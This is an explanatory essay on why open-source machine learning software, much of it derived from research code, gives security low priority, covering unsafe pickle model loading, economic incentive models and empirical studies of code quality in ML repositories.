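# Why machine learning software gives security low priority: research culture, release speed and incentives

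## How research code ends up running commercial AI services

People use machine learning software to train models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and to run them. Most of the widely shared tools are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change them. Many began as research code, which its authors wrote to produce the results of a paper or an experiment and did not expect strangers to run. Some of that code is now production infrastructure, meaning that an organisation's live services depend on it. Practitioners have complained since at least 2019 that the field gives security low priority, and the complaint has several possible explanations.

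### The layers of the software

A company that offers an AI service runs several programs together. Engineers define and train a model in a framework, which is a library of mathematical building blocks. PyTorch is a leading example. An inference server, also called an inference engine, loads the trained model and answers requests to it over a network. vLLM, a common choice, and its competitor SGLang both came out of academic research. Experiment trackers such as MLflow record the settings and results of each training run, so that a team can later tell which data and options produced which model. Researchers do much of their daily work in notebooks, documents that mix text with code and let them run the code piece by piece from a web browser. Jupyter is the standard one. A notebook server runs whatever code it receives, so anyone who can reach it can run code on it.

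Each of these programs relies on many others. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Much of this is ordinary software, such as monitoring tools that any web service might use, but a company that installs one well-known package may also end up running old research code it never chose.

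### From a paper's repository to a product

The usual path starts with publication, when authors put their code in a public repository alongside the paper. *What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?* (2020) cites earlier work that lists credit and extra citations among the benefits of doing so. Neither depends on whether the code is secure. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can break published defences, describes typical research code as messier and less well documented than production code, since nobody designed it for production. Research code is also much smaller, which leaves fewer places for flaws.

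Zhang (2019), in *An Explorative Study of GitHub Repositories of AI Papers*, examined more than 1,700 repositories and found that they were often poorly written, hard to set up and unmaintained, and that many were eventually abandoned. The picture may be less bleak for scientific software in general. After curating a catalogue of maintained projects, Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) concluded, in the words of their title, that *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*. The projects that companies adopt are ones that have survived, so they may not share the problems of the average paper's repository.

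A repository that does become popular first gains outside users. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani (2026) collected 1,388 code releases that accompanied papers at four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of the GitHub repositories among them, 71.1% had at least one fork, a copy that someone else can develop separately. Outside users then ask for features, such as support for another model, a way to spread the work over several machines, or a network interface through which other programs can send requests. Each request is reasonable, but meeting it can change who is able to send input to the program.

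One research release is a tool that works out which version of a program a remote machine is running by pasting the machine's address into a command and passing that command to the operating system. This was acceptable in the experiment because the researchers typed the addresses themselves. Rani points out that if the same code runs behind a public scanning service, a visitor can type a command of their own where the address should go.

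The last step is adoption by companies, which makes early choices hard to undo because other programs now rely on them. In an early 2019 article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Ben Lorica and Mike Loukides pointed to the internet as a precedent. It grew out of the ARPAnet, an academic network whose builders expected it to reach no more than a few hundred sites and did not think it needed security. Lorica and Loukides accepted that a machine learning demo might not need security either, but they worried about demos that are later put to real use.

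### What counts as a security flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's owner did not intend. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, has more than a dozen official definitions, most of which describe a weakness that some threat could exploit. Once a flaw is public, it may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* page defines as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. According to OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* entry, partner organisations around the world assign these IDs, and security staff use the records to make sure they are discussing the same problem.

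A security advisory describes a software flaw and its fix. A typical one, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), describes how a specially made model file could corrupt the memory of a computer running PyTorch and perhaps let the file's author run code there. The flaw's severity score is 8.8, or "high". Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* record lists the same flaw under its CVE number and gives PyTorch 2.10.0 as the version that fixes it.

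Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's machine over a network, is about the worst thing that can happen to a server. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the copy shipped with version 2.6, describes how training across several machines allows it. The machines send each other work, and "for performance reasons" the software does not check who is sending it. It accepts connections from anywhere and runs what it receives, so anyone who can reach the network can run code with the PyTorch user's privileges. The design assumes a private network where everyone is trustworthy, as a laboratory's might be.

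According to the policy, PyTorch's developers do not consider this a vulnerability, since they documented it and warned users against it. Their view fits the definition above, since the owner intended the design. But a dangerous design like this may then never get a CVE, in which case anyone counting CVEs will miss it.

Static analysis tools check source code for suspicious patterns without running it, and often label each match with a CWE number from a standard catalogue of software weakness types. They are practical to run on thousands of repositories, but much worse at determining whether an attacker could reach the suspicious line. Rani ran two of these tools on the conference code and got 132,431 candidate findings. Of the findings then reviewed in context, 44.80% were relevant to security.

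### Why opening a model file can run a program

Nearly every account of machine learning security mentions pickle, Python's built-in format for saving the objects a program holds in memory, such as lists, tables and custom structures. It is very convenient for researchers because one line of code saves an object and another loads it. According to the manual for Python's *pickle* module, JSON, a common text format, by default handles only some of Python's basic types and no custom ones. Pickle can save almost anything, mostly without extra work. This suits a half-trained model, which combines huge grids of numbers, settings, custom components and the state of the training procedure. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the format's spread to its ease of use, and PyTorch built its own saving and loading on top of it.

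The trouble is in how loading works. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object, and some instructions import a function by name and call it. Honest files need this, because certain objects can only be rebuilt by a function. By default, though, nothing limits which function the file may name. The manual gives a harmless example, a complete pickle of 35 bytes:

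```
cos
system
(S'echo hello world'
tR.
```

The opening `c` imports the function named after it, `system` from the module `os`. This function passes commands to the operating system. The bracket marks where the function's input begins, `S` supplies the text "echo hello world", `t` packs that text up as input, `R` calls the function, and the full stop ends the file. Loading the file makes the computer print "hello world", and it would run a different command if one were put in the same place.

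In 2009, the manual for Python 3.1 already told programmers never to unpickle data from an untrusted source. Researchers who load only files they saved themselves run little risk, and for years that was normal. This changed when people began to download each other's models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and when servers began to exchange pickled objects over networks.

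In 2022, Hugging Face released SafeTensors, a safer format that stores only the model's numbers, and PyTorch added a safer loader that refuses any function outside a short approved list. PyTorch made this loader the default only in version 2.6, about two years later, and the change broke existing programs. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the announcement on PyTorch's forum, the developer mikaylagawarecki called the old default "inherently unsafe" and pointed to an intern at ByteDance who had attacked the company's training runs by planting code in saved models.

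The maintainers of some libraries (the people with authority to accept changes and publish releases) have switched the new protection off because users want to load models that the restricted loader rejects. Flair, a library for language processing, is one example. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickles and found at least one model that the loader would reject in 15.4% of them. The restricted loader has also had flaws of its own. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) record describes remote code execution through it in version 2.5.1 and earlier, and the 2026 advisory described above concerns the same component.

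Pickle appears to persist in older Hugging Face projects, while new ones mostly avoid it. Kellas and colleagues found that about 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model in March 2025. In *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues found pickle models in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the later sample holds only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier one covered repositories of every age, including many that keep an old pickle beside a newer SafeTensors copy. Attackers can also exploit weaknesses other than pickle. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), which covers sites that host models, lists both unsafe loading and the careless running of text as code among the recurring weaknesses.

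### Four explanations

Lorica and Loukides made an early statement of the complaint in the O'Reilly article. They wrote that security in software generally "falls out of the picture when deadlines get tight," and argued that machine learning was worse off, with more pressure to deliver and less understanding of the issues. They offered no data and did not separate several explanations that lead to different predictions.

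Perhaps authors neglect security because they are not rewarded for it. Academic careers depend on papers and citations. Many conferences check that the code released with a paper is available, works and reproduces the results, but Rani notes that this check, called artifact evaluation, does not cover security. If rewards are the cause, authors who know the safe method should still choose the quick one even when no deadline is near, and security should improve once a customer, employer or conference pays for it or demands it.

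Pressure from competitors to release quickly is a separate explanation, since it can crowd out security even among people who are paid to care about it. Inference servers compete on day-0 support, the ability to run a new model on the day of its release. If this explanation is right, flaws should cluster in code written in a hurry, around launches and new features, and projects with close rivals should have worse security than similar projects without them. Release cadence, or how often a project publishes a new version, should also matter. We would also expect some developers to have known about a problem and put off fixing it.

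Another possible explanation is that researchers don't know enough about security. Machine learning researchers train in statistics and programming, and few of them study how attackers think. If this is the cause, the same mistakes should appear in code written without time pressure, researchers should be surprised to hear of them, and training or safer defaults should help more than extra time. People who know security should also write safer code. However, static analysis flagged possible unsafe loading of data, the type of weakness that includes pickle, in 611 of the 1,388 releases that Rani took from security conferences. These results suggest that expertise is not enough to prevent the problem, but they can't show that it makes no difference, because they are raw tool reports and there is no matching set of ordinary machine learning papers to compare them with.

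All three causes can operate at once. A doctoral student may never have taken a security course, may have reviewers who care only about speed, and may know that another group will release a similar system next month. The causes can also reinforce each other, because people have little reason to learn about security if nobody rewards them for it. Evidence for one cause is not evidence against the others. Cases where one cause weakens while another strengthens are more informative, such as when a company hires a project's authors and pays for security while the race with its rivals speeds up.

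The remaining explanation is that all young software may have these problems, and AI software may merely attract more people who look for holes in it. Dark Reading's *Expert Insights* article describes a period before the turn of the millennium when the software industry fixed one publicised bug after another without improving the underlying engineering, a habit known as "penetrate and patch". If this explanation is right, machine learning projects should have about as many flaws as other projects of the same age and size once both have had the same scrutiny, and they should improve as they mature. Reported vulnerabilities should rise with the number of people searching, whatever happens to the quality of the code. A count of vulnerabilities alone can therefore be a misleading measure of security. PyTorch's developers built its restricted loader to make loading safer, and the flaws that people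 then found in it added to PyTorch's list of CVEs.

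## What economic theory and academic rewards predict

Well before AI was a business, economists studied how incentives such as weak rewards and pressure to release affect commercial software. They mostly had companies like Microsoft in mind, so some of their assumptions fail for code that a doctoral student gives away.

### Who pays when software fails

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. One of his examples was cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so the banks grew careless. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

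In economics, an externality is a cost that one person's decision imposes on others. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might happily pay $100 to protect their own machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. Similarly, the developers of a machine learning inference server decide how carefully to write it, but a break-in mostly hurts the companies that run it and their customers.

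Buyers could correct this by paying more for secure software, if they could recognise it. Anderson explains the difficulty with a well-known model of the used car market. Suppose a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars won't sell, so the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars are sold. The problem can be worse with software, because sometimes even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is, as Anderson and Moore point out in *The Economics of Information Security*.

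Anderson traces the rush to release software to three features of the market. A product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs a lot while further copies cost almost nothing, and switching is expensive for users. Together these tend to produce one dominant firm, so arriving early is very valuable. Anderson therefore calls Microsoft's supposed philosophy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", which critics mocked, perfectly rational in such a market. Security also makes work harder for outside developers, whose programs attract users to the platform. Windows NT had access controls, for instance, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which often made the controls irrelevant.

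On this theory, vendors should eventually improve security, but late. *Economics*, a chapter in a later edition of Anderson's textbook, describes this happening at Microsoft. By the early 2000s, insecure versions of Windows had annoyed customers so much that Bill Gates halted development until the engineers had taken a course in secure coding. Later releases had fewer exploitable flaws, and those flaws were shorter-lived. Anderson saw the same early neglect in telephone exchanges, IBM's mainframes and the first Symbian phones.

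### Release early, patch later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) formally models part of this argument. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a million do, so a vendor with a large market has good reason to release a buggier product early and repair it afterwards. Makers of physical goods can't do this because they must repair each item separately. With two competing firms in the model, the one with the more valuable product enters the market earlier than a monopolist would and with more bugs, but it also invests more in patching.

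The version published in 2006, *Research Note—Sell First, Fix Later*, still finds that a monopolist in its model releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, which fits badly with complaints about haste. Customers benefit from having a product sooner, so they lose something by waiting for a cleaner one. This is a fair defence of fast-moving machine learning projects, whose users may well prefer a flawed tool in March to a polished one in December. It is less convincing for flaws that mainly hurt people who never chose the software.

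Releasing software early also lets users find its bugs. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, modelled a vendor that learns about bugs from its users' automatic error reports, of which Mozilla was receiving 2.5 million a day. The vendor also loses goodwill, and loses it faster when there are more bugs or more users, so a bug that surfaces while the product has few users does little damage. New open-source projects seem to be in much the same position. But security flaws often cause no errors in normal use. A server that loads any pickle file it receives works normally until someone sends a malicious one, so its users have nothing to report.

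Anderson gives another reason to doubt that patching can catch up. In his example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, apparently by mistake, and the correct figures strengthen his argument.) One way around this problem is to remove a whole class of bugs at once. Moving from pickle to SafeTensors does this, because a file that holds only numbers has no instructions for an attacker to misuse.

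Competition may not always lead to more haste and less security. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied web browsers, which are free to users, as most machine learning tools are. The firms in Jo's model earn a fixed amount from each user and choose how much to invest in security. Some users are loyal and never switch. The others divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to each one's security. If a firm's cost rises with the square of its security level, every firm ends up choosing

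s = √[ (1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ ]

where s is the security level, B the share of loyal users, n the number of firms, a the revenue per user and φ a measure of how expensive security is. A monopolist has no users to win, so n = 1 gives zero. Two firms give the highest level. After that each new rival lowers it, because a given improvement wins fewer users when many firms are competing for them. Going from two firms to ten cuts each firm's security by 40%.

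Jo then examined 586 browser vulnerabilities from 2007 to 2016. Vendors patched faster when the market was more concentrated, although the effect weakened when one vendor became too dominant. Patching speed isn't the same as security at release, and Jo's model assumes that users judge browsers by security alone. If companies choose an inference server by its speed and by how soon it runs new models, the same competition should lead developers to invest in those qualities instead of security.

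### Where free research code differs

Some of the theory carries over easily. Copies of research code cost nothing, and a popular project attracts contributors and tutorials that make it more useful. Even when nothing is sold, being first can bring citations, users, job offers and perhaps a company later. Lock-in is probably weaker, since anyone may fork the code, and a company can switch inference servers fairly easily if both accept the same requests. Some lock-in remains, though. Existing programs broke when PyTorch made its safer loader the default.

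Arora and colleagues assume that someone will be there to write the patch, and this is the assumption that most clearly fails for research code. In their model, a vendor invests in fixes because they make its product worth more to customers. A doctoral student, by contrast, graduates and moves on to another project. Zhang found that authors eventually abandon many paper repositories, which leaves users with the early release but no later fixes.

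Buyers can inspect open-source software, but in practice a company can't read the hundreds of millions of lines that Cesarano and Monperrus counted, so the used car problem remains. Attackers can read the code too, and they may have more reason to. *Economics* notes that volunteers who run a successful open-source project now face capable opponents, some of whom can sell a working attack for a large sum.

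Free code is also close to what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and there is no practical way to keep people out. The work of securing it is similar. Every company that runs a free inference server would benefit from an audit, but each would prefer that another company paid for it. According to Anderson and Moore, when security depends on everyone's total effort, as it may in testing, whoever has the most to gain per dollar spent does the work and the others free-ride. If this is right, most security work on popular AI projects should come from a handful of heavy users.

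One careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability however careful the others are. Adding programmers therefore increases the risk, while adding testers improves testing. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, more competent programmers. But a research project that suddenly becomes popular is likely to gain many contributors before it has anyone whose job is to test their work.

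### What academic credit rewards

The committees that award academic jobs, promotions and research grants look mainly at a candidate's papers, where those papers appeared and how often other researchers cite them. Releasing code can help if it leads more people to cite the paper, but maintaining that code helps much less. An author who fixes a security flaw three years after publication gets no new paper for it and has less time to write the next one.

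Releasing code was once unusual in some fields. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) examined 500 papers from a medical imaging conference between 2014 and 2018 and found that only 36 (7.2%) had released code. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of papers with code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major conferences in machine learning, robotics and control.

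Papers with code also receive more citations. Zhou and colleagues found that popular repositories generally accompany highly cited papers. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) drew on an earlier effort to reproduce machine learning papers and found higher citation rates for papers that others could reproduce and for those with available code. *Position* (2026), a paper about making research easier to verify, covered five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that papers with official public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without any.

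It is hard to tell how much of this is a reward for sharing. Well-known groups may release more code and would attract citations anyway, and authors may take more trouble over the code for their best papers. In the medical imaging study, public data was associated with 60.8% more citations a year, but the researchers couldn't control for authors' reputations, so they declined to call the link causal. *Position* also describes its result as a correlation. It reports that the share of accepted papers with code has fallen, so the prospect of extra citations evidently doesn't persuade everyone.

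Even if releasing code did double a paper's citations, the reward would be the same whether the code's loader was safe or unsafe. The incentive might even favour the unsafe loader, because people are more likely to build on code that runs at the first attempt, and pickle makes that easy.

Conferences could make security a condition of the credit they give, but artifact evaluation, as Rani noted, doesn't cover it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has published tips for releasing research code since 2020. Its recommendations include a licence, a "readme" file that introduces the project, and a file listing the other software the code needs. These help other people run the code but don't establish whether it is safe to run.

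Reproducibility and security can conflict. Authors who want others to get the same results should record the exact version of every package they used. Anyone who installs those versions two years later also gets any flaws that the packages' maintainers have since fixed.

The NeurIPS tips also provide some evidence of how well advice works without a reward. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) compared repositories from three leading conferences in 2024 in *Position*, a separate paper that argues for better software engineering in machine learning research. Repositories from NeurIPS were no more likely than the others to list their dependencies and were the least likely to have a licence. Dependency files became a little more common around 2020, even at another conference, so the advice may have had some effect at first. The comparison suggests that any effect was small or spread across the whole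 field.

### Does skipping tests get papers out sooner?

Wolter and Veeramacheneni present the case against their own position as an "alternative view". Research groups compete, and a group that doesn't write tests, document dependencies or package its code will publish earlier. Neural networks are also awkward to test because training them is slow and expensive, two runs may give different results, and often nobody can specify the correct output in advance.

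They accept that skipping this work probably saves time in small, short projects. But they reply that researchers tend to stay with a subject for years, so each project builds on the code of the last, and a mistake in the evaluation code can invalidate a whole project. New members of a group also have to reproduce earlier results, which is slow when they must guess which software versions their predecessors used. This argument is plausible, but it rests on experience. Neither argument includes a measurement of how many weeks good engineering takes at the start or saves later.

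Their survey allows a partial check of whether time pressure explains the neglect. If authors skipped only tasks that take time, quick tasks should usually get done. Python users can list a project's dependencies with a single command, yet fewer than half of the repositories from one 2024 conference had either of the two standard files for this. Some projects give the same information elsewhere, so fewer omit it than this figure suggests. Still, lack of reward or knowledge explains skipping a task of a few seconds better than a deadline does. Time pressure probably explains missing tests, which take longer to write, but it can't account for all of the neglect.

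The reply also applies better to ordinary bugs than to security flaws. A mistake in the evaluation code damages the author's own results, so a far-sighted author has a selfish reason to catch it. An unsafe loader doesn't harm someone who loads only files they saved themselves. A group could follow all of Wolter and Veeramacheneni's advice and produce well-tested code that still lets a stranger take over a user's machine.

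### A worked example

Some invented figures make it easier to see how these incentives combine. Suppose that a flaw in a program has a 2% chance of causing $10 million of damage to its users, an expected loss of $200,000. Security work costing $10,000 would remove the flaw. The work is clearly worth doing for everyone taken together, but the author gains only to the extent that the losses come back to them, through refunds, damages under a contract or customers who leave. The work pays for the author if

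share of losses borne × $200,000 > $10,000

or in other words if the author bears more than 5% of the losses. Now suppose that the work also delays a launch, which costs the author another $50,000 because a competitor gets there first. The total cost is then $60,000 and the threshold rises to 30%.

| Author | Share of losses borne | Losses the author avoids | Author's net gain, no delay | Author's net gain, with delay |
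|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0% | $0 | −$10,000 | −$60,000 |
| Startup | 2% | $4,000 | −$6,000 | −$56,000 |
| Vendor with contracts | 20% | $40,000 | +$30,000 | −$20,000 |

The student and the startup lose money on the work even when there is no hurry, so a longer deadline alone wouldn't change their decision. They would need a subsidy, a requirement or a cheaper way to make their software secure. Only the vendor's decision depends on the launch. It does the work if the delay costs less than $30,000 and skips it otherwise. The figures leave out pride and conscience, which also motivate people, and many volunteers fix flaws that would never cost them anything.

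When a student's project becomes a company with contracts, the share of losses it bears might rise from nothing to 20%, which by itself would make the security work worthwhile. But the company now has rivals and investors, so delay also costs more, and once that cost passes $30,000 the company skips the work again. Growth in the number of users makes the work more worthwhile by raising the expected losses. If those losses rise to $1 million and delay costs $50,000, the share the company must bear to justify the work falls from 30% to 6%, so a company bearing 20% does the work before launch.

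The vendor can also launch first and fix the flaw afterwards. If a tenth of the original $200,000 loss falls on users before the fix is ready, the vendor avoids 20% of the remaining $180,000, or $36,000, and pays $10,000 for the work without delaying the launch. It gains $26,000, whereas it would have lost $20,000 by doing the work before launch. Arora and colleagues' advice to sell first therefore holds here, as long as the fix stays cheap. If other programs have come to rely on the unsafe behaviour and the fix now costs $40,000, the vendor will never fix the flaw, because doing so would save it only $36,000.

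*Research Note—Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) modelled two kinds of software vendor: one that runs its software for customers, as sellers of access to AI models do, and one that ships software for customers to run themselves. In the model, the vendor that runs the software bears more of the cost of defects, yet it does best by releasing the software earlier and with more defects than the other vendor, and by patching a smaller proportion of them. It still makes a larger profit than the other vendor.

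## Studies of code quality in machine learning repositories

Academic credit gives authors a reason to publish code that others can use, but little reason to test or maintain it. Most of this code is public, so researchers can count how often authors test or maintain it anyway. Ross and Forde complained in *Refactoring Machine Learning* that some published results depended on untested, hard-to-read code that only one researcher had ever seen. Other researchers have since searched thousands of repositories for tests, licences, tidy code and other marks of good engineering. The connection between good engineering and security is fairly loose.

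### What paper repositories contain

For *Position*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni wrote a program that collected the GitHub links in papers accepted at three leading conferences in 2024. The program then checked the top folder of each repository for files and folders with certain standard names. It covered 1,008 repositories from ICML, 898 from ICLR and 1,568 from NeurIPS. The table gives the results for ICML.

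| Feature | Purpose | Share of ICML repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Readme | Introduces the project | 95% |
| Licence | Gives others permission to use the code | About 50% |
| Dependency file | Lists the other software the code needs | 39.2% |
| Packaging | Lets others install the code as a library | About 25% |

Few repositories had automated tests or workflows that rerun the tests whenever someone changes the code. ICLR repositories did slightly better than those from the other two conferences, but the numbers were low at all three, even though most of these projects have several authors who could break each other's work.

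Readmes have become more common in ICML repositories since 2014, while the share of repositories with a licence has stayed near half. Lack of time doesn't explain the difference, because adding a licence takes less time than writing a readme. A readme probably does more to attract users and citations than a licence does.

The program examined each repository as it stood in 2025. Some authors will have added a licence or tests after their paper appeared, so the figures may overstate the quality of the code they first released. The program also seems to have followed every GitHub link in a paper, including links to established tools that the authors merely used, which would raise the figures too. On the other hand, the figures for tests and dependencies may be too low, because the program missed tests in unusual places and some projects list their dependencies in a packaging file instead. The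 packaging figure adds the shares for two types of file, so it counts any repository with both types twice.

*More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter, Veeramacheneni and Hoyt, 2025), a revised version of the study, adds two more publication venues and still finds that the field neglects some practices.

The missing licences affect which code companies use. If a project has no licence, GitHub's terms let other people view and fork it but do nothing else with it. A company with careful lawyers will avoid such code or ask the authors for permission. This is another reason the projects that become production infrastructure may differ from the average paper repository.

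*Good Tools are Half the Work* (2023) found somewhat better results in a different sample, with about 63% of the deep learning repositories using at least one conventional software engineering tool. One tool is a low standard, though, and tools for managing and maintaining software were the rarest. The study also looked for 74 tools made specifically for developing and running machine learning models and found only 20 of them in use. About half of the repositories used one of those 20, TensorBoard, which graphs a model's progress during training, so researchers evidently do adopt tools that help with their experiments.

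### Is machine learning code worse than other code?

These figures can't show that machine learning is unusual, because code from other fields may be just as untidy. Siddik and Bezemer, in *Do Code Quality and Style Issues Differ Across (Non-)Machine Learning Notebooks?*, made a very large comparison. They took 246,599 notebooks published between 2015 and 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Of these, 177,252 loaded at least one machine learning library and 69,347 loaded none. Siddik and Bezemer then ran Pylint, a widely used static analysis tool for Python, which rates code from 0 to 10:

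rating = max(0, 10 − 10 × (5E + W + R + C) / L)

Here L is the number of lines of code, E the number of likely errors, W the number of less serious warnings, R the number of suggestions for restructuring, and C the number of departures from style conventions, such as overlong lines. An error counts five times as much as any other issue.

The median rating was 2.2 for the machine learning notebooks and 3.3 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but in a sample this large almost any difference would be. The effect size is more informative. It was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every notebook in one group has a better rating than every notebook in the other. If you picked one notebook from each group at random, the machine learning notebook would have the worse rating about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

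Even this small gap may come mostly from the way Siddik and Bezemer ran the tool. They didn't install the packages that each notebook needed, and Pylint reports an error when it can't find a package. Machine learning notebooks load about six packages on average, while the others load between three and four. Dividing the published error totals by the number of notebooks gives these averages:

| Errors per notebook | Machine learning | Other |
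|---|---|---|
| Package not found | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Undefined variable | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| All other errors | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Excluding errors caused by missing packages, both groups have about 2.1 errors per notebook, although the machine learning notebooks are much longer. The median machine learning notebook has 75 lines and four errors, which lower its rating by 2.7 points, more than twice the gap between the two groups' median ratings.

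Siddik and Bezemer defend their choice by arguing that people who download someone else's notebook will run into the same errors. This is reasonable for measuring how easily others can use the code, but a package missing from the researchers' computer is weak evidence of how carefully the notebook's author worked. Siddik and Bezemer also suggest that many machine learning users come from other disciplines and never learned software engineering. That would support the explanation that notebook authors lack knowledge, but the study has no data on their backgrounds.

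Earlier researchers compared whole projects by counting code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain, whether or not they are bugs. Their results conflict. *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance* (Mignard, Costiou and Etien, 2026) reports that a 2020 comparison of 59 deep learning systems with 59 traditional ones found no significant difference. *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics* (Agh, Cimendag and Wagner, 2026) describes another 2020 comparison, in which 1,048 data science projects had more functions with too many inputs and variables than 1,099 other projects. The researchers suspected that the usual conventions suit mathematical code badly, and a function that trains a model may well need a dozen settings. A 2021 study of 74 machine learning projects found a lot of duplicated code, mainly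 because researchers copied a model to try a variation on it.

These comparisons give little support to the idea that machine learning code is much less tidy than other code. They fit better with the explanation that it has the ordinary faults of all young software. But Siddik and Bezemer's comparison group, the other notebooks on Kaggle, consists mostly of data analyses written for similar purposes, so their results would not show a difference from professionally maintained software, such as a web server.

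### Which projects have cleaner code

If machine learning software improves as it matures, or when its developers adopt professional habits, then more mature or professionally run projects should have better code. Two studies looked for such differences in NICHE, a collection of 572 popular machine learning projects. Its creators judged each project on eight practices, including testing, documentation and continuous integration (automatically building and testing the software after each change).

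In *An Evidence-Based Study on the Relationship of Software Engineering Practices*, Giordano, Della Porta and colleagues compared 436 projects that followed most of the practices with 130 that didn't. They looked for ten code smells, such as very long functions and deeply nested data. The well-engineered projects had fewer of all ten, whether they were small, medium or large, and most of the differences were big. It is harder to tell which practice accounts for this. Among large, well-engineered projects, those with continuous integration clearly had less of only one smell, an overcomplicated way of building lists, and the correlation was weak.

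Agh and colleagues analysed the code, as of November 2025, of the 279 projects in the collection that were still active. They counted occurrences of 20 kinds of general smell and 12 kinds specific to machine learning, such as loading a table of data without stating what type of value each column holds. The general smells were 41 to 94 times as common as the machine learning ones, depending on the size of the project. This ratio depends heavily on which patterns the tools detect, and it doesn't show which type does more harm.

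Agh and colleagues found no significant relationship between the density of general smells and a project's size, age, number of contributors, rate of change or use of continuous integration. Machine learning smells were rarer in projects that developers changed often, but they also had no significant relationship with a project's age or use of continuous integration.

The result for continuous integration is weak evidence because only 35 of the 279 projects lacked it, and a moderate benefit could easily be missed with so small a group. The result for age is more relevant to whether these problems are limited to young software. If projects became cleaner as they aged, the older ones should have had fewer smells per line. However, every project in the sample was more than five years old, so any improvement may have come earlier. Following the same projects over time would be a better test than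 comparing different projects on one date.

The two studies also disagree about contributors. Giordano and colleagues found slightly more of several smells in projects with more contributors, while Agh and colleagues found no relationship. This may be because Agh and colleagues counted smells per 1,000 lines, whereas Giordano and colleagues' counts rose with the amount of code, and projects with many contributors tend to have more code.

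Mignard and colleagues studied whether code quality was related to model performance in 265,363 notebooks entered in Kaggle competitions. They measured performance by each notebook's final score on hidden data. General code quality, as measured by Pylint, had almost no relationship with the score. Notebooks that broke any of 34 rules specific to data science tended to score slightly worse.

People with strong competition records broke fewer of the data science rules but made slightly more general Python errors. They may be avoiding mistakes that lower their score and ignoring the rest, or they may simply know the machine learning libraries better. Competition scores depend on neither tidy code nor security, so it would be unsurprising if competitors neglected security too. The notebooks with the most votes from other users were no better written than the rest, so votes don't help people find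 well-written code to reuse.

### How many improvements return to the original

Authors who don't maintain their code might still benefit from others' work. Someone who forks a repository can fix a problem and offer the change to the owner in a pull request. If the owner accepts it, everyone who later downloads the original gets the fix. Bhatia, Eghan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a change taxonomy for machine learning pipelines*, measured how often this happens. In 2019 they collected 1,346 repositories that implemented methods from academic papers, and their 67,369 forks. In a sample of 94 repositories, the paper's own authors had written only 30%, and other researchers or volunteers had written the rest.

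Bhatia and colleagues found that only 9% of the forks contained any changes. Developers submitted changes from 41.6% of these to the original repositories, whose owners accepted about half. Multiplying the three figures suggests that around 2% of forks improved the original. The paper also reports totals of 607 pull requests and 316 acceptances, which don't fit these percentages and would put the share below 0.5%.

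Many people seem to fork a repository just to keep a copy, so a low share isn't necessarily a sign of neglect. The owners weren't especially unresponsive either. They took a median of seven hours to review a proposed change, compared with almost 28 hours for packages on NPM, the main source of shared JavaScript code. They accepted 52% of proposals, compared with 60% on NPM. The main shortage seems to be of people who change the code and offer their changes.

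Bhatia and colleagues read 378 changes that had stayed in forks, to see what the original repositories were missing. Most were for the fork owner's own experiments, such as different training settings, and would have been of little use to anyone else. Still, the researchers estimate that the original repositories missed out on 11.4% of bug fixes and 13.6% of new features. The changes came from the 23 repositories with the most active forks, so the estimates are for unusually active projects. Around half of the repositories had no modified forks, so no outsiders were publicly fixing them.

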